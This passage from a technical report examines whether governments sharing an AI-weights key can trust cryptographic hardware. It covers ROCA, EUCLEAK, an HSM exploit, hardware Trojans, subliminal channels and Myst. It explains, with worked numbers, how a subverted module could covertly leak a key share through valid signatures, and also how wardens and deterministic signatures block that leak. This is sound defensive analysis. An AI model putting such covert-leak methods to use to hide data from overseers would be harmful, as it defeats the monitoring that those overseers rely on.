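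Verifying a constant in a standard also does not guarantee that a device uses it. Juniper's customers would have had to extract Q from the software after every update and compare it with the published value. They could not rely on the built-in self-test, because the intruder had also changed its expected answer. The comparison may be impossible on a sealed HSM whose owner cannot read the software.

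Checking the constant would not have revealed the idle second generator either. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues suggest limiting the damage from such errors by hashing random numbers before making them public, or by using separate generators for nonces and keys. Both measures would help in a key module, but the members would again have to confirm that the module they received contains them.

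### GEA-1 and Kuznyechik

Suspicious design choices also appear in European standards. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute designed GEA-1 in 1998 to encrypt mobile data on GPRS, a network technology common in the early 2000s. The cipher combines three shift registers and has a 64-bit key, but Schneier on Security's *Intentional Flaw in GPRS Encryption Algorithm GEA-1* (2021) reports that its real strength is only 40 bits. This makes an attacker's search about 17 million times shorter than the key length implies.

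The weakness comes from how the key sets the registers' starting positions. The researchers who found it considered such an interaction "highly unlikely to occur by chance". GEA-1 has no equivalent of d, so anyone who discovered the flaw could exploit it. In this respect it is closer to Crypto AG's machines than to Dual EC.

Kuznyechik, which Russia adopted as a cipher standard in 2015, is a more ambiguous case. The cipher uses a table that replaces each of the 256 possible byte values with another. Its designers indicated that they had generated the table randomly, but the cryptographer Léo Perrin and colleagues found a strong mathematical structure in it that a random choice would almost never produce. Nobody has published an attack that uses the structure, and it may be harmless. But the designers have not convincingly explained it, and a foreign government cannot check how they chose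 the table. It can avoid the risk by using a different cipher, which is simple in software but may not be possible in a module that another state has built and sealed.

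## Infineon's weak keys and the limits of testing chips

A government that can't open a foreign-made module usually relies on tests by a laboratory that could open it. The German company Infineon makes chips for identity cards, passports and security tokens, and many of these chips had passed some of the strictest tests available. In January 2017, Czech and Slovak researchers discovered that anyone could use a public key created on these chips to work out the matching private key. Nemec, Sys and colleagues (2017) announced the flaw in *ROCA* that October and published the full method two weeks later in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*.

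### Primes with a fingerprint

An RSA key starts from two secret prime numbers, p and q. The owner publishes N, the product of the two, and the system is secure as long as nobody can recover the primes from N. In a 2048-bit key, each prime is 1024 bits long.

Most software finds such a prime by picking a random number and testing it and its neighbours, which is slow on a smart card. Infineon's shortcut, "Fast Prime", saved time by constructing candidates that no small prime could divide. Every prime it produced had the form

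p = k × M + (65537ᵃ mod M)

where k and a are random, M is the product of the first several primes (2 × 3 × 5 × … × 701 for a 2048-bit key), and "mod M" means the remainder after dividing by M.

Powers of 65537 leave very few remainders when divided by some small primes. Dividing 65537 by 11 leaves 10, and every power of it leaves either 1 or 10. Infineon's p and q therefore always left 1 or 10, and so did N. In an ordinary key, N can leave any remainder from 1 to 10. Dividing Infineon's N by 37 left only 1, 10 or 26, out of 36 possible remainders. An ordinary key would match both patterns about once in 60 times, and would practically never match the pattern for all the primes in M. Anyone could therefore recognise an Infineon key from its public half in microseconds.

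The 1,024-bit primes contained only about 309 bits of real choice, 53 in k and 256 in a. That is still far too many to guess, but an attacker doesn't have to guess them all. In *Reconstructing ROCA*, Bernstein and Lange (2017) looked at the remainders after division by 2 × 11 × 37 × 97 × 331, which is about 26 million. Infineon primes could leave only six different remainders, compared with 11 million for ordinary primes, so six guesses give the attacker almost 25 bits of information about p.

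The attacker keeps the small primes that offer the best bargains of this kind and ignores the rest. Once the attacker knows what p leaves when divided by a number at least half as long as p itself, a method that Don Coppersmith published in the 1990s calculates the rest. For 2048-bit keys, Nemec and colleagues found a suitable 553-bit divisor, which reduced the search to 21 billion guesses at about a fifth of a second each:

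| Key length | Guesses, at worst | Time on one processor core, at worst | Price on rented computers in 2017, at worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1024 bits | 550 million | 97 days | $76 |
| 2048 bits | 21 billion | 141 years | about $40,000 |

A thousand cores would break any of the weak 2048-bit keys within two months, and the average key would take half as long as the worst case. An attacker needs only the public key and never has to handle the card.

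### Estonia's identity cards

Estonians use their identity cards to sign documents and vote online. Estonia lets people look up citizens' public keys, so Nemec and colleagues could check the keys of a random sample of 130,152 citizens. They found weak keys on 55 per cent of these citizens' cards and on all 4,414 cards they checked from e-residents, foreigners with an Estonian digital identity.

On 3 November 2017 Estonia suspended the digital certificates of 760,000 cards issued over the previous three years, according to the Estonian Information System Authority's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018). The authority later put the number at 800,000. It knew of no abuse of the flaw, but factoring a public key leaves no trace on the card. Bernstein and Lange guessed, without having an example, that serious attackers had found the weakness years earlier and had been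 quietly exploiting it.

The affected chips date from 2012 at the latest, so the flaw went unnoticed for about five years. It may have been longer, because Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function* puts the first use of Fast Prime at around 2010. Some of the same researchers had shown in August 2016 that Infineon's keys were visibly non-random, but they did not find out until January 2017 that this made the keys breakable. After learning that an attack existed, Bernstein and Lange reconstructed its main ideas in only a day.

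Nobody has shown that Infineon or anyone else planted the flaw. Infineon could have chosen the method for its speed, an ordinary commercial motive, and a similar method published in 2006 avoids the weakness by starting from a random value instead of a fixed one. Bernstein and Lange point out that a deliberate weakness could look just like this and offer "plausible deniability". Planting this one would have been reckless, because anyone who studied the keys could exploit it, whereas only the holder of a secret number can use the trapdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG. But the CIA and BND took much the same risk with Crypto AG's machines.

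Infineon's random number generator was sound, but the library had a flaw in how it turned random bits into primes. Even if nine governments had each contributed perfect randomness to a shared RSA key, a module using this library would still have produced a breakable key.

### What the certificates covered

The flawed library was in products certified under both of the main schemes for testing cryptographic hardware. One is FIPS 140, the US and Canadian standard for cryptographic modules. Infineon's chips passed version 140-2, which 140-3 has since replaced. An accredited laboratory checks that the module uses approved algorithms and gives the right answers to test inputs. It also examines how users log in, how keys enter and leave, whether the module tests itself when it starts, and, at the higher security levels, how the casing responds to tampering. The laboratory mostly confirms that required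 features are present and work, so a module could have all of them and still leak its key in a way the standard doesn't cover.

Common Criteria, the international scheme, involves more attacks on the product. The manufacturer writes a document called a security target, which defines the part of the product under evaluation and the threats it should resist. A laboratory then tests those claims. In Germany the federal cybersecurity agency, BSI, recognises the laboratories and issues the certificates. The AVA_VAN rating, from 1 to 5, describes how capable an attacker the product withstood. At level 5, laboratories attack chips with specialised equipment and considerable inside knowledge.

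According to Infineon, BSI certified Fast Prime as part of the library, and the evaluations found no mathematical weakness. Several things may explain why they missed it. German certification reports on such chips state that the procedure does not rate the strength of the cryptographic algorithms. According to Nemec and colleagues, Infineon provided the library only as compiled code. The certification scheme also gives a product credit if its design is hard for outsiders to obtain. This makes some sense as protection against thieves, but it discourages manufacturers from publishing new methods of generating primes for mathematicians to examine.

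*Breaking the Estonian ID card revisited* (Švenda, 2025) describes what each party to a chip's certification knows and what its incentives are. The manufacturer understands the design but is less skilled at attacking it, and wants to start selling. The laboratory has the skills but too little time, and may lose a customer if its analysis is tough. The certifying agency employs experts, but they do no direct testing. The buyer does not know what was tested. Švenda, one of ROCA's discoverers, had asked about the chip in a newer Estonian card. He could not get the design files, and could get samples only by signing an agreement that would have stopped him publishing the results.

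Švenda lists 26 publicly reported attacks and flaws from 1996 to 2025. Academics working alone found 16 of them, and evaluation laboratories helped find two. He acknowledges that the list understates what laboratories catch, because they and the manufacturers rarely publish the flaws they fix. Even so, outsiders with less access repeatedly found flaws that certification had missed.

Both schemes are designed to catch a manufacturer's mistakes, and they rely on documents and samples that the manufacturer supplies. They don't verify that each module delivered to a customer matches the sample, so such a certificate would not have protected Turkey from its rigged Philips machine.

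### Keys taken from working devices

Infineon's chips had a second flaw, which lasted even longer. Roche (2024) found in *EUCLEAK* that the company's library leaked secret keys through electromagnetic emissions. The flaw went undetected for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations, all at AVA_VAN level 4 or 5.

It affects ECDSA, a common signature method that needs a fresh secret number k for every signature. The device calculates a public number r from k, and then

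s = (h + r × d) ÷ k

where h is a digest of the message, d is the secret key, and the arithmetic is modulo a large prime. The signature consists of r and s. Anyone who learns k can turn the formula around and calculate d = (k × s − h) ÷ r. As a small example modulo 23, let d = 9, k = 5, r = 7 and h = 4. Then s is 18, because 5 × 18 and 4 + 7 × 9 both leave a remainder of 21. Someone who knows k works out 5 × 18 − 4 = 86, which leaves 17, and then looks for the number that gives 17 when multiplied by 7. That number is 9, the secret key.

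Infineon's library took a varying amount of time to divide by k. Roche held a probe over the opened chip, read the timing from its emissions, and recovered k. The attack needs a few minutes with the device, about €10,000 of equipment, and roughly a day of computing afterwards. It yields the secret key, so a thief can make a working copy of the device and return the original. Roche demonstrated this on a YubiKey, a popular login token. The flaw also affects older versions of the YubiHSM 2, a small commercial HSM, according to GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2024-45678* (2024).

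The attack took two years to develop, far longer than a laboratory can spend on one product. A thief would find it hard to get physical access to a module that a government kept in a guarded room, but a visiting maintenance technician from the supplier state might have enough time alone with it.

An attack on another HSM in 2019 needed no physical access. Researchers at Ledger, a French maker of cryptocurrency wallets, assumed that an intruder already controlled the server containing the module but had no password for the module. Ledger Donjon's *Everybody be Cool, This is a Robbery!* (2019) describes how they installed monitoring tools inside the HSM, which the manufacturer allowed customers to program. They then took example commands from the documentation, changed bytes at random, and sent the results to functions that required no login. They found about 14 memory errors, one of which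 let them run any code they chose.

They could then extract every key. They also altered the random number generator to make future keys predictable, and exploited a flaw in the software update check to install a backdoor that survived a full update. A customer who discovered the break-in and installed the manufacturer's fix could therefore have kept generating keys that the intruder could predict.

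The manufacturer has since fixed the flaws. Ledger did not name the manufacturer, but Surdhar (2019), writing for a rival in *Entrust response to SSTIC HSM security vulnerability*, reported that Thales/Gemalto had disclosed working with Ledger. Ledger Donjon notes that independent teams seldom examine HSMs because the devices are expensive and kept in secure locations. A supplier state would not need to do any of this work, since its industry writes the software and signs the updates.

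### Why predictable bits pass statistical tests

A buyer can also collect a generator's output and look for patterns. The simplest test counts the 1s. A million fair bits should almost always contain between 498,500 and 501,500 of them. Other tests count repeated sequences or try to compress the data. Each test detects a particular kind of regularity.

Suppose a device contains no randomness. It encrypts the numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on with AES, the standard modern cipher, under a key that the maker chose, and outputs the results. The maker can reproduce every bit, but the output still passes the tests, because any practical test that could distinguish AES output from random bits would break AES.

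Evaluators try to address this by testing the physical noise before the chip processes it. They need the manufacturer's help to reach that point in the circuit, and a subverted chip could produce highly random noise and then discard it.

### A random number circuit with altered doping

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change made to a chip's circuit during design or manufacture. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) describes one that adds no parts and changes no wiring. Chip factories dope silicon by implanting traces of other elements in it, which controls how each transistor conducts. A dishonest factory can make part of a circuit output a permanent 1 or 0 by swapping the type of doping in a few places.

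Becker and colleagues applied this to the design of the random number generator in Intel's processors. The generator collects physical noise and uses it to set a 128-bit key and a 128-bit counter, then encrypts the counter with AES to produce its output. Their Trojan fixes most of these bits at values the attacker knows. With 32 bits left free, the attacker has to try only about four billion possibilities, but the output still passed NIST's suite of statistical tests.

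The generator also has a built-in self-test that runs it on a fixed input and compares a 32-bit checksum of the output with a stored value. Frozen bits would normally cause a mismatch, but the checksum has only about four billion possible values, so the attacker can simulate different frozen values until one set produces a match. Intel had deliberately left out other ways of looking inside the generator because attackers might have used them too. Becker and colleagues worked from the published design and did not manufacture an altered processor.

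A buyer who suspected this Trojan could detect it. With 32 free bits, the generator can produce only about four billion different 128-bit blocks, so a sample of a few million would probably contain an exact repeat, which an untampered generator would practically never produce. The attacker could make detection harder by leaving 60 bits free, because a large intelligence agency could still search 2⁶⁰ possibilities. A repeat would then be likely only after more than a billion blocks, or about 20 gigabytes of output. A fast processor can generate that in minutes, but a sealed module that uses its random bits internally might never output that much.

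### Comparing chips with their designs

Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014) showed in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* that an electron microscope can reveal doping changes of the kind Becker and colleagues had assumed microscopes would not reveal. Sugawara's team made a chip with circuits that differed only in their doping, stripped it down to the layer where the wiring touches the silicon, and imaged it. Contacts above different kinds of doping collected charge differently, so they appeared brighter or darker, which distinguished all four possible combinations. However, this layer can require up to 16 times as many images as a metal layer.

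In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested how well such inspection works on four whole chips, with features of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. After the chips were manufactured, one team made 40 small changes to the design files so that they no longer matched the chips. The other team photographed the chips with an electron microscope and used software to search for the differences. It found 37, and the three it missed were all on the 28-nanometre chip. The software also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, the small standard circuits from which designers assemble a chip.

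These results are encouraging for key modules, because secure chips tend to use older manufacturing methods. According to Roche, 40 nanometres is the most common size for smart cards, and the inspectors found every change at that size. Large AI processors have much smaller features and far more cells. At the same rate of one false alarm per 3,000 cells, a chip with 100 million cells would produce over 30,000 alarms for people to check.

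The method compared layouts, so it would not have caught a change made only to the doping. It also assumes that the design files contain no Trojan. That assumption suits a company that designs its own chip and worries about a foreign factory. If the supplier state had put a Trojan in the design itself, the chip would match the files.

Inspection also destroys the chip, so members could examine only a sample of their modules. If the supplier had altered every module, examining one would be enough. If it had altered only five in a batch of a hundred, a random sample of ten would miss all five 58 per cent of the time. The members would have to destroy half the batch to reduce that risk to 3 per cent.

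### HAWK and the price of an audit

Most of these checks need skilled people, who are scarce, and AI has begun to do some of their work. HAWK was a digital signature scheme, designed to resist quantum computers, that NIST was considering as a standard. Experts had reviewed it for two years, according to *Claude Mythos Shows AI Can Outpace Human Cryptography Research* (Paganini, 2026). In July 2026, Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that researchers using its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a serious weakness in the scheme. *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the work took 60 hours, cost about $100,000 and cut HAWK's key strength in half. For example, an attack that had needed 2¹²⁸ steps would then need 2⁶⁴.

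The attack uses a previously unnoticed symmetry in HAWK's mathematics. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) reports that the attack recovered a key for HAWK-256, a small version meant as a challenge, in under four hours on one server. HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme the day after the announcement, according to The Hacker News (2026). No working product depended on HAWK. In December, Claude also found a theoretical quantum attack on the kind of mathematics behind two schemes that NIST has standardised, although The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026) reports that both remain secure.

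At $100,000 per algorithm, each of nine governments could pay for its own audit of every cipher in a shared key system. Most of Crypto AG's customers could not have matched the NSA's mathematicians, however much they spent. But a state that pays to use models for its audits may become dependent on foreign suppliers again, because the best models also come from a few countries. American licensing rules had already interrupted access to two of them that June. The lower price also helps attackers, who need to find only one flaw.

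HAWK's designers had also published everything about it, whereas Infineon kept Fast Prime secret. An AI model could have examined Infineon's public keys for patterns, as the researchers did, but it could not have reviewed an algorithm that only the company and its evaluators had seen. It also would not have found the hidden number behind Dual_EC_DRBG's constants without solving the mathematical problem the generator relies on.

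Researchers are also using AI to look for hardware Trojans. *PEARL* (2025), from a University of Missouri team, reported that language models could recognise Trojans in a chip's design code with up to 97 per cent accuracy. The tests used public benchmark circuits, which the models may have encountered in training, and a supplier would presumably hide its Trojan more carefully. Language models can also help a supplier do this. *Unleashing GHOST* (Faruque et al., 2024) reported that models wrote Trojans for several circuits, and every working one escaped a detection tool based on machine learning. Checking design code also works only if the supplier hands over the real code, and it cannot detect a change that the factory later makes to the doping.

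## Arms-control sensors and devices that leak secrets in their output

A module that holds a good key can leak it only through its output, so a government that can't fully inspect the circuit might try to control the output instead. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, faced a similar problem with arms-control treaties in the 1970s and 1980s. He discovered that a device can hide secrets in messages that pass every check.

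Suppose the United States wants to detect nuclear tests with a seismometer buried in the Soviet Union. Simmons called the country that receives the data the "monitor" and the country where the sensor sits the "host." The monitor needs to know that the readings are genuine, because the host might replace the record of a suspicious tremor with readings from a quiet day. The host needs to know that the device sends only seismic readings, because the monitor might also use it to spy. Simmons assumed that both sides would cheat if they could.

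The seismometers were easier to protect than their data. According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter in Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, the design put them in a steel tube, in a drill hole filled with concrete, where they would probably detect any attempt to dig them out. Their data still had to cross the host's territory.

### From shared keys to signatures

The sensor and the monitor could share one secret key. In an example from Simmons (1985), *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, the sensor adds 16 zeros to the end of a 48-bit message and encrypts the result as a single block. The monitor decrypts the block and accepts it only if the zeros are there. A host that sends a made-up block has one chance in 65,536 of having it accepted.

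However, the host can't read the block either, so it can't tell whether the sensor is spying. The monitor can hand over the key after each message, but by then the message has already been sent. If the host received the key earlier, it could forge readings. Simmons found no way to solve this problem with a single shared key.

Public-key cryptography removed the conflict. The sensor encrypts each message with a secret key, and both countries hold a matching key that can only decrypt. The host can read every message before forwarding it but cannot forge one. This is a digital signature, and the design used RSA.

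The countries still had to decide who would know the sensor's secret key. If one country's officials knew it, that country could disown an embarrassing message by claiming that an official had defected and forged it. The sensor therefore had to generate its key internally, after both sides had sealed the package.

Simmons (1988) went further in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*. He chained two or more authentication channels, contributed by different parties, so that each party had to trust only the part it had supplied. An undetectable forgery would require all the parties to collude. He called this a complete technical solution, but he assumed that the sensing equipment was trustworthy and that any cheating would involve the data.

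Versions of these ideas have been used in practice. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (Draelos) recommended public-key authentication for treaties with many members. Sandia National Laboratories (2014) described monitoring stations that sign their data and are kept in locked vaults or buildings. The stations send the status of an intrusion switch along with their readings.

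### Counting missiles without finding them

Simmons recalled in *The history of subliminal channels* (1998) that in 1978 the United States was considering a way to let the Soviet Union count its Minuteman missiles without learning where they were. Giant trucks would move 100 missiles among 1,000 silos, sometimes carrying a missile and sometimes a dummy. A Soviet first strike would have to destroy all 1,000 silos to be sure of hitting the missiles.

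Each silo would contain a sealed package with a sensor and a Soviet-built cryptographic module. The package would report whether a missile was present and sign the answer so that the Americans could not forge it. The Americans would pass on the signed answers without revealing which silo each came from, and the Soviets would check that no more than 100 answers were "yes".

The scheme depended on each answer revealing nothing more than yes or no. Ten extra bits would be enough to identify the silo, because they can represent 1,024 numbers. If the Soviet module could hide those bits in its signature, the Soviets would need to destroy only 100 silos.

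Simmons realised that a signature could carry extra bits if the same message had more than one valid signature. In one signing method, the signer finds a number whose square, modulo some large number, equals the message, and anyone can check the signature by squaring it. Modulo 77, the squares of 2, 9, 68 and 75 all leave a remainder of 4, so all four are valid signatures for the message 4, and the choice among them conveys two bits. The Americans would square whichever signature they received, get 4 and forward it.

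Simmons called this a subliminal channel. He published the idea in 1983 as a story about two prisoners who plan an escape through letters that their warden reads. The warden finds nothing suspicious in the letters because the hidden message is in their authentication data.

The early channels carried only a couple of bits per message, and two bits would have told the Soviets only which quarter of the silo field a missile was in. By 1998, the most popular signature methods could potentially hide a couple of hundred bits. According to ScienceBlogs' *Revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), the NSA accepted that Simmons's method worked in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent in practice. The United States never used the scheme, and Simmons attributed this to its cost.

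The details of this history are uncertain, but this doesn't affect the mathematics. Simmons wrote one account about 20 years later, using notes that he no longer fully understood. A reader of ScienceBlogs doubted the background because SALT II, the arms treaty of the time, did not require any reduction in Minuteman missiles. Simmons may therefore have confused them with the newer MX.

### Large messages in random numbers

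Simmons found much more room for hidden messages in signatures that use a fresh random number. In the ElGamal method, a signed message consists of three numbers of equal length, one for the message and two for the signature. He calculated that protection against forgery needs only as many bits as one of these numbers contains, which leaves the same number of bits for a hidden message.

The receiver recovers the message by reversing the formula that exposed Infineon's keys, using the secret key d to find the random number k. With the same numbers as before, d = 9, r = 7, h = 4 and s = 18, the receiver computes 4 + 7 × 9 = 67, which is 21 modulo 23, and looks for the number that gives 21 modulo 23 when multiplied by 18. That number, 5, is k. If the signer had chosen 5 as its hidden message instead of picking it at random, the receiver would now have the message.

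This channel works only if the receiver knows the signing key, which a manufacturer could arrange. A slower method does not require the receiver to know the key. The device and its maker agree on a place in the signature, such as bits 72 to 81, and the device tries one value of k after another until the ten bits to be leaked appear there. This takes about 1,024 attempts on average, and one signature could identify a silo.

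### How a module could leak its share

A multinational key module might sign a record of each request that it approves. Suppose it also holds a 256-bit share of the key, and that its maker has given every module a hidden number. For each signature, a subverted module would do the following:

1. Pick a random k and compute a signature.
2. Hash the signature together with the hidden number and look at the last bit of the result.
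3. If that bit matches the next bit of the share, release the signature. Otherwise discard it and try again.

For a share that begins 1 0 1 1, the process might go like this:

| Signature | Bit of the share | Results for each attempt | Attempt released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | second |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | first |
| 3 | 1 | 0, 0, 1 | third |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | first |

Each attempt succeeds half the time, so the module needs two attempts on average. The maker hashes every signature with the hidden number and reads one bit from the result. After 256 signatures, the maker has the whole share. At one signature a day, that would take less than nine months. A module that leaked ten bits at a time would need only 26 signatures, but each would take about a thousand attempts, and the delay might reveal the leak.

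The other members could test the module from outside for years without noticing. Every signature is valid. The module discards about half of its candidates, but nobody can tell which half without the hidden number, so the remaining signatures look as random as any others. Comparing two signatures on the same message doesn't help, because an honest module would also produce different ones. The module could hide the extra attempts by always taking the same time to answer.

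An expert who dismantled one module and found the hidden number could read the leaks from every other module that used the same number. In 1996 the cryptographers Adam Young and Moti Yung described a way for the maker to prevent this, and called it kleptography. The device contains only the maker's public key and uses it to encrypt what it leaks. Someone who takes the device apart can discover the leak but cannot read it, because the device never contained the matching private key. Dual_EC_DRBG works in a similar way.

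In 2014, Mihir Bellare, Kenneth Paterson and Phillip Rogaway studied the broader threat, which they called algorithm-substitution attacks. In such an attack, someone replaces a legitimate encryption program with one whose output looks the same to users but reveals secrets to the attacker. Their paper showed that these attacks work against many common encryption methods that use fresh randomness. Deterministic methods that keep a running state, such as a message counter, can resist them.

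### Taking away the module's choices

The leak depends on the module having several valid signatures to choose from. *Nuclear Command and Control* recommends a completely deterministic signature method, such as RSA, as the remedy. If the rules fix how to prepare the message, it has only one valid RSA signature, which anyone can verify with the public key. The module can't keep generating signatures until it gets one that leaks secret information.

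ECDSA can also be deterministic if the module calculates k from the message and its secret key by a published rule. This is harder to verify because checking a signature doesn't show an outsider how the module chose k. A subverted module could follow a different, secret rule and still produce the same signature whenever someone repeated a message.

The members also have to control the message that the module signs. If the module can add its own time stamp or serial number, it can try different values until the signature carries the bit to be leaked.

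If a signature has to use randomness, the module can choose the random number jointly with another party. *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature* (Desmedt, 1988) assigns that role to an "active warden", who alters the exchange as well as reading it. In the paper's signature method, the device first commits to a random number by sending it in encrypted form, so that it can't change the number later. The warden then adds its own random number, and the device has to use the combination.

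The powers modulo 23 from the Dual_EC_DRBG example show how a warden can check this without learning the secret. The module picks 7 and sends 5⁷ = 17. The warden replies with 4, so the module must use 7 + 4 = 11. Since 5⁴ = 4, the warden expects the signature to contain 17 × 4 = 68, which is 22 modulo 23. An honest signature contains 5¹¹, which is also 22, so it passes. The warden isn't told the 7 or the 11, and couldn't work them out if the numbers were realistically large. The module had to commit to its 7 before it saw the 4, so it couldn't steer the result.

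Desmedt suggested that the host country could be the warden in treaty verification. Each government could likewise put its own computer between its key module and the outside world. This computer would never need access to the share, and the government would only have to trust it not to help the module leak.

Some channels would remain. A module could signal a 1 by refusing to complete a signature, although Desmedt points out that the warden would notice. It could also vary the timing or strength of its electrical signals, which needs a physical remedy. Its public key could carry information too, because the module chooses it. Young and Yung showed that a device could hide an encrypted copy of one of an RSA key's secret primes inside the public number N. Desmedt thought this kind of leak less serious because a public key stays the same and so can carry only a limited amount of information,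 but that amount could be enough to reveal the private key.

### How warhead inspectors handle suspicion

Researchers who design equipment for inspecting nuclear warheads must also satisfy two sides. An inspector wants to confirm that a warhead is real by measuring its radiation before the host dismantles it. The measurement would also reveal design secrets, so the researchers put an information barrier between the detector and the inspector. The barrier processes the data and shows only pass or fail.

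The host has to be confident that the barrier doesn't leak secrets (certification), and the inspector has to be confident that its output is accurate (authentication). These requirements conflict. A Los Alamos National Laboratory presentation summed up the difficulty as "Who gets it last?", since whoever has private access to the equipment might tamper with it.

The New START treaty between the United States and Russia, which expired in February 2026, gave the host country extensive access to the inspectors' equipment. According to *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), inspectors who brought their own equipment had to send it 30 days early. The host could examine and partly disassemble it for eight hours with the inspectors present, and stored it between uses. This access was tolerable because the equipment only counted neutrons,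 mostly to confirm that an object was not nuclear.

Joint design gives both sides a reason to trust the equipment from the start. Britain and Norway developed an information barrier together, and Hoibraten (2011) reports that each country built a prototype from the agreed design, using simple, modular and commercially available parts. In a 2010 exercise that the UK government (2012) described, the host supplied and operated the inspection equipment but agreed to random selection.

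With random selection, the parties build several identical devices, and the host examines them all. The inspector then picks one at random for the measurement and takes another home to dismantle in private. Los Alamos called this complex and expensive, and advised using it only when necessary.

Vavrek and colleagues tried to detect tampering without dismantling the equipment. The inspector runs the equipment through a secret sequence of random settings before handing it over, then repeats the sequence afterwards and compares the results. The team built a gamma-ray detector and tampered with its software in two ways. One attack duplicated some of the radiation counts during a known inspection period, so that a weapon with a tenth of its nuclear material missing would look complete. The test detected both attacks. But the first run requires an untampered device, so the test can't reveal a weakness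 that the manufacturer built in.

### An inspection device from the age of the Apple II

By 2019, after about thirty years of research, nobody had demonstrated an information barrier that both sides could fully accept. In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, Kütt and Glaser (2019) blamed this on a lack of trust in the electronics and proposed using much older ones. They built their device around an Apple IIe, whose 6502 processor was designed in the 1970s.

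The 6502 has only 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a modern processor, and enthusiasts have photographed and reconstructed its entire circuit. The chip also has too little computing power to hide much extra activity. Kütt and Glaser add that a manufacturer in the 1970s is very unlikely to have planted a weakness for defeating warhead inspections, because nobody had yet designed the inspection equipment.

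The device sorts gamma rays into twelve energy ranges and compares the count in each with the count from a trusted reference object, called the template. For each range, it calculates (M − T)² ÷ T, where M is the count from the inspected object and T is the count from the template, and then adds the twelve results. The object fails if the total exceeds an agreed threshold.

Kütt and Glaser used radioactive cobalt as the reference object and added a weak caesium source to simulate a fake. They measured each arrangement 150 times, and the results clearly distinguished the fake from the reference. Such a measurement would take two to three minutes at the radiation levels they expect in an inspection.

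Kütt and Glaser did not test a real warhead. The template would contain secret information that the device has to protect. The two cards that connect the detector to the computer also contain newer parts. It is also hard to confirm that a particular chip is an unaltered 6502, because companies still make them. They planned to look into X-ray microscopy and ways to determine a chip's age.

In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) describe a circuit that uses no processor or software. It has about 500 parts, such as resistors and transistors, that are large enough for inspectors to X-ray or test individually. The sensitive signal passes through only 15 of them. The device could distinguish highly enriched from depleted uranium, but the researchers acknowledge that someone could still substitute a malicious part. They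 have not worked out how to trace the parts' origins or authenticate the detector and the rest of the equipment.

### What would work for a key module

Simmons's sensor was easier to supervise than a key module because its data were not secret and the host could read everything it sent. A key module has to hide its share from everyone, including the government that owns it, so its owner can check the output only if the rules determine in advance what that output should be. Deterministic signatures and jointly chosen randomness make this possible. They also simplify Vavrek's test, because a deterministic module should give the same output both times. But a module that misbehaves only after receiving one particular 256-bit number would pass, since random testing would almost certainly miss that number.

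Random selection would also work, as long as it happened before the modules generated any keys. Suppose the supplier state delivers ten modules to each of the other eight members, and each member uses one at random and dismantles the other nine. To decrypt alone in a six-of-nine scheme, the supplier would do best to rig one module in each of five batches, and the chance that all five members would pick the rigged one is one in 100,000. The members would have to destroy 72 modules, and the method protects them only if their experts would recognise a rigged module when they opened one.

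The selection would have to start again after each repair or software update. If the host agrees, an inspector can dismantle a warhead detector after use, but opening a key module after it has received its share would risk exposing the share. Members would therefore have to rely on seals, guards and their earlier inspections.

Old or very simple electronics have large circuits that are easy for an inspector to examine but also easier for a thief to probe, so the module would need a well-guarded room to make up for its weaker casing. A 6502 could probably rebuild a 32-byte key from six shares, since this takes only a few multiplications, but it would be far too slow to decrypt the weights. Even at one byte per clock cycle, far faster than it could manage, a 5.6-terabyte file would take 65 days. The members would have to give the key to a modern machine, with billions of transistors that they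 could not check in the same way.

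## Myst: one key device built from rival makers' chips

Simmons and the warhead inspectors tried to make a single suspect device trustworthy. *A Touch of Evil* (Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues, 2017) instead assumes that some of the purchased chips have already been subverted. Its device, Myst, splits each key among chips from competing manufacturers. The key stays secret if at least one chip in the group has not been subverted, even if nobody can tell which one.

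Myst can protect a key even when every chip has been subverted, as long as those responsible do not work together. If one chip leaks to American intelligence and another to Chinese intelligence, each agency gets only part of the key.

Engineers have long used several chips to guard against faults. The Boeing 777's flight computer, for example, does each calculation on three processors and takes a majority vote. But copying a secret key onto three chips would make it less safe, because a thief could take it from any of them. Each of Myst's chips holds a different share of the key, and threshold cryptography lets them use the key without assembling it.

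### A board of 120 smart cards

The prototype is a circuit board with 120 programmable smart cards in 40 groups of three. Each group combines cards from three manufacturers. A controller chip passes messages between the cards and an ordinary host computer. The cards sign their messages and encrypt anything secret, so a compromised controller can block messages but can't forge them or read the secrets in them.

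A single card takes about 119 milliseconds to decrypt and 517 milliseconds to sign. A group takes less than 1 per cent longer, because its cards work at the same time. Generating a key takes a group noticeably longer than a single card, because the group's cards have to exchange messages. Three cards need about 0.3 seconds more than one, and ten need nearly twice as long. Together, all 40 groups can perform 315 decryptions or 77 signatures a second. A coalition that decrypts its model weights a few times a year would need only one group.

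The cards are also cheap, at $1 to $20 each compared with more than $10,000 for a commercial HSM, according to Mavroudis's slides for *A Touch of Evil*. A home-made version with a USB hub and a few card readers costs about $60. The cards had passed FIPS 140-2 at one of its two highest levels, Level 4 according to the paper and Level 3 according to the slides.

### Generating a key that no chip knows

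Myst's chips create a key as follows:

1. Each chip picks a random secret number and calculates a public part from it.
2. Each chip sends the others a hash of its public part. This is its commitment.
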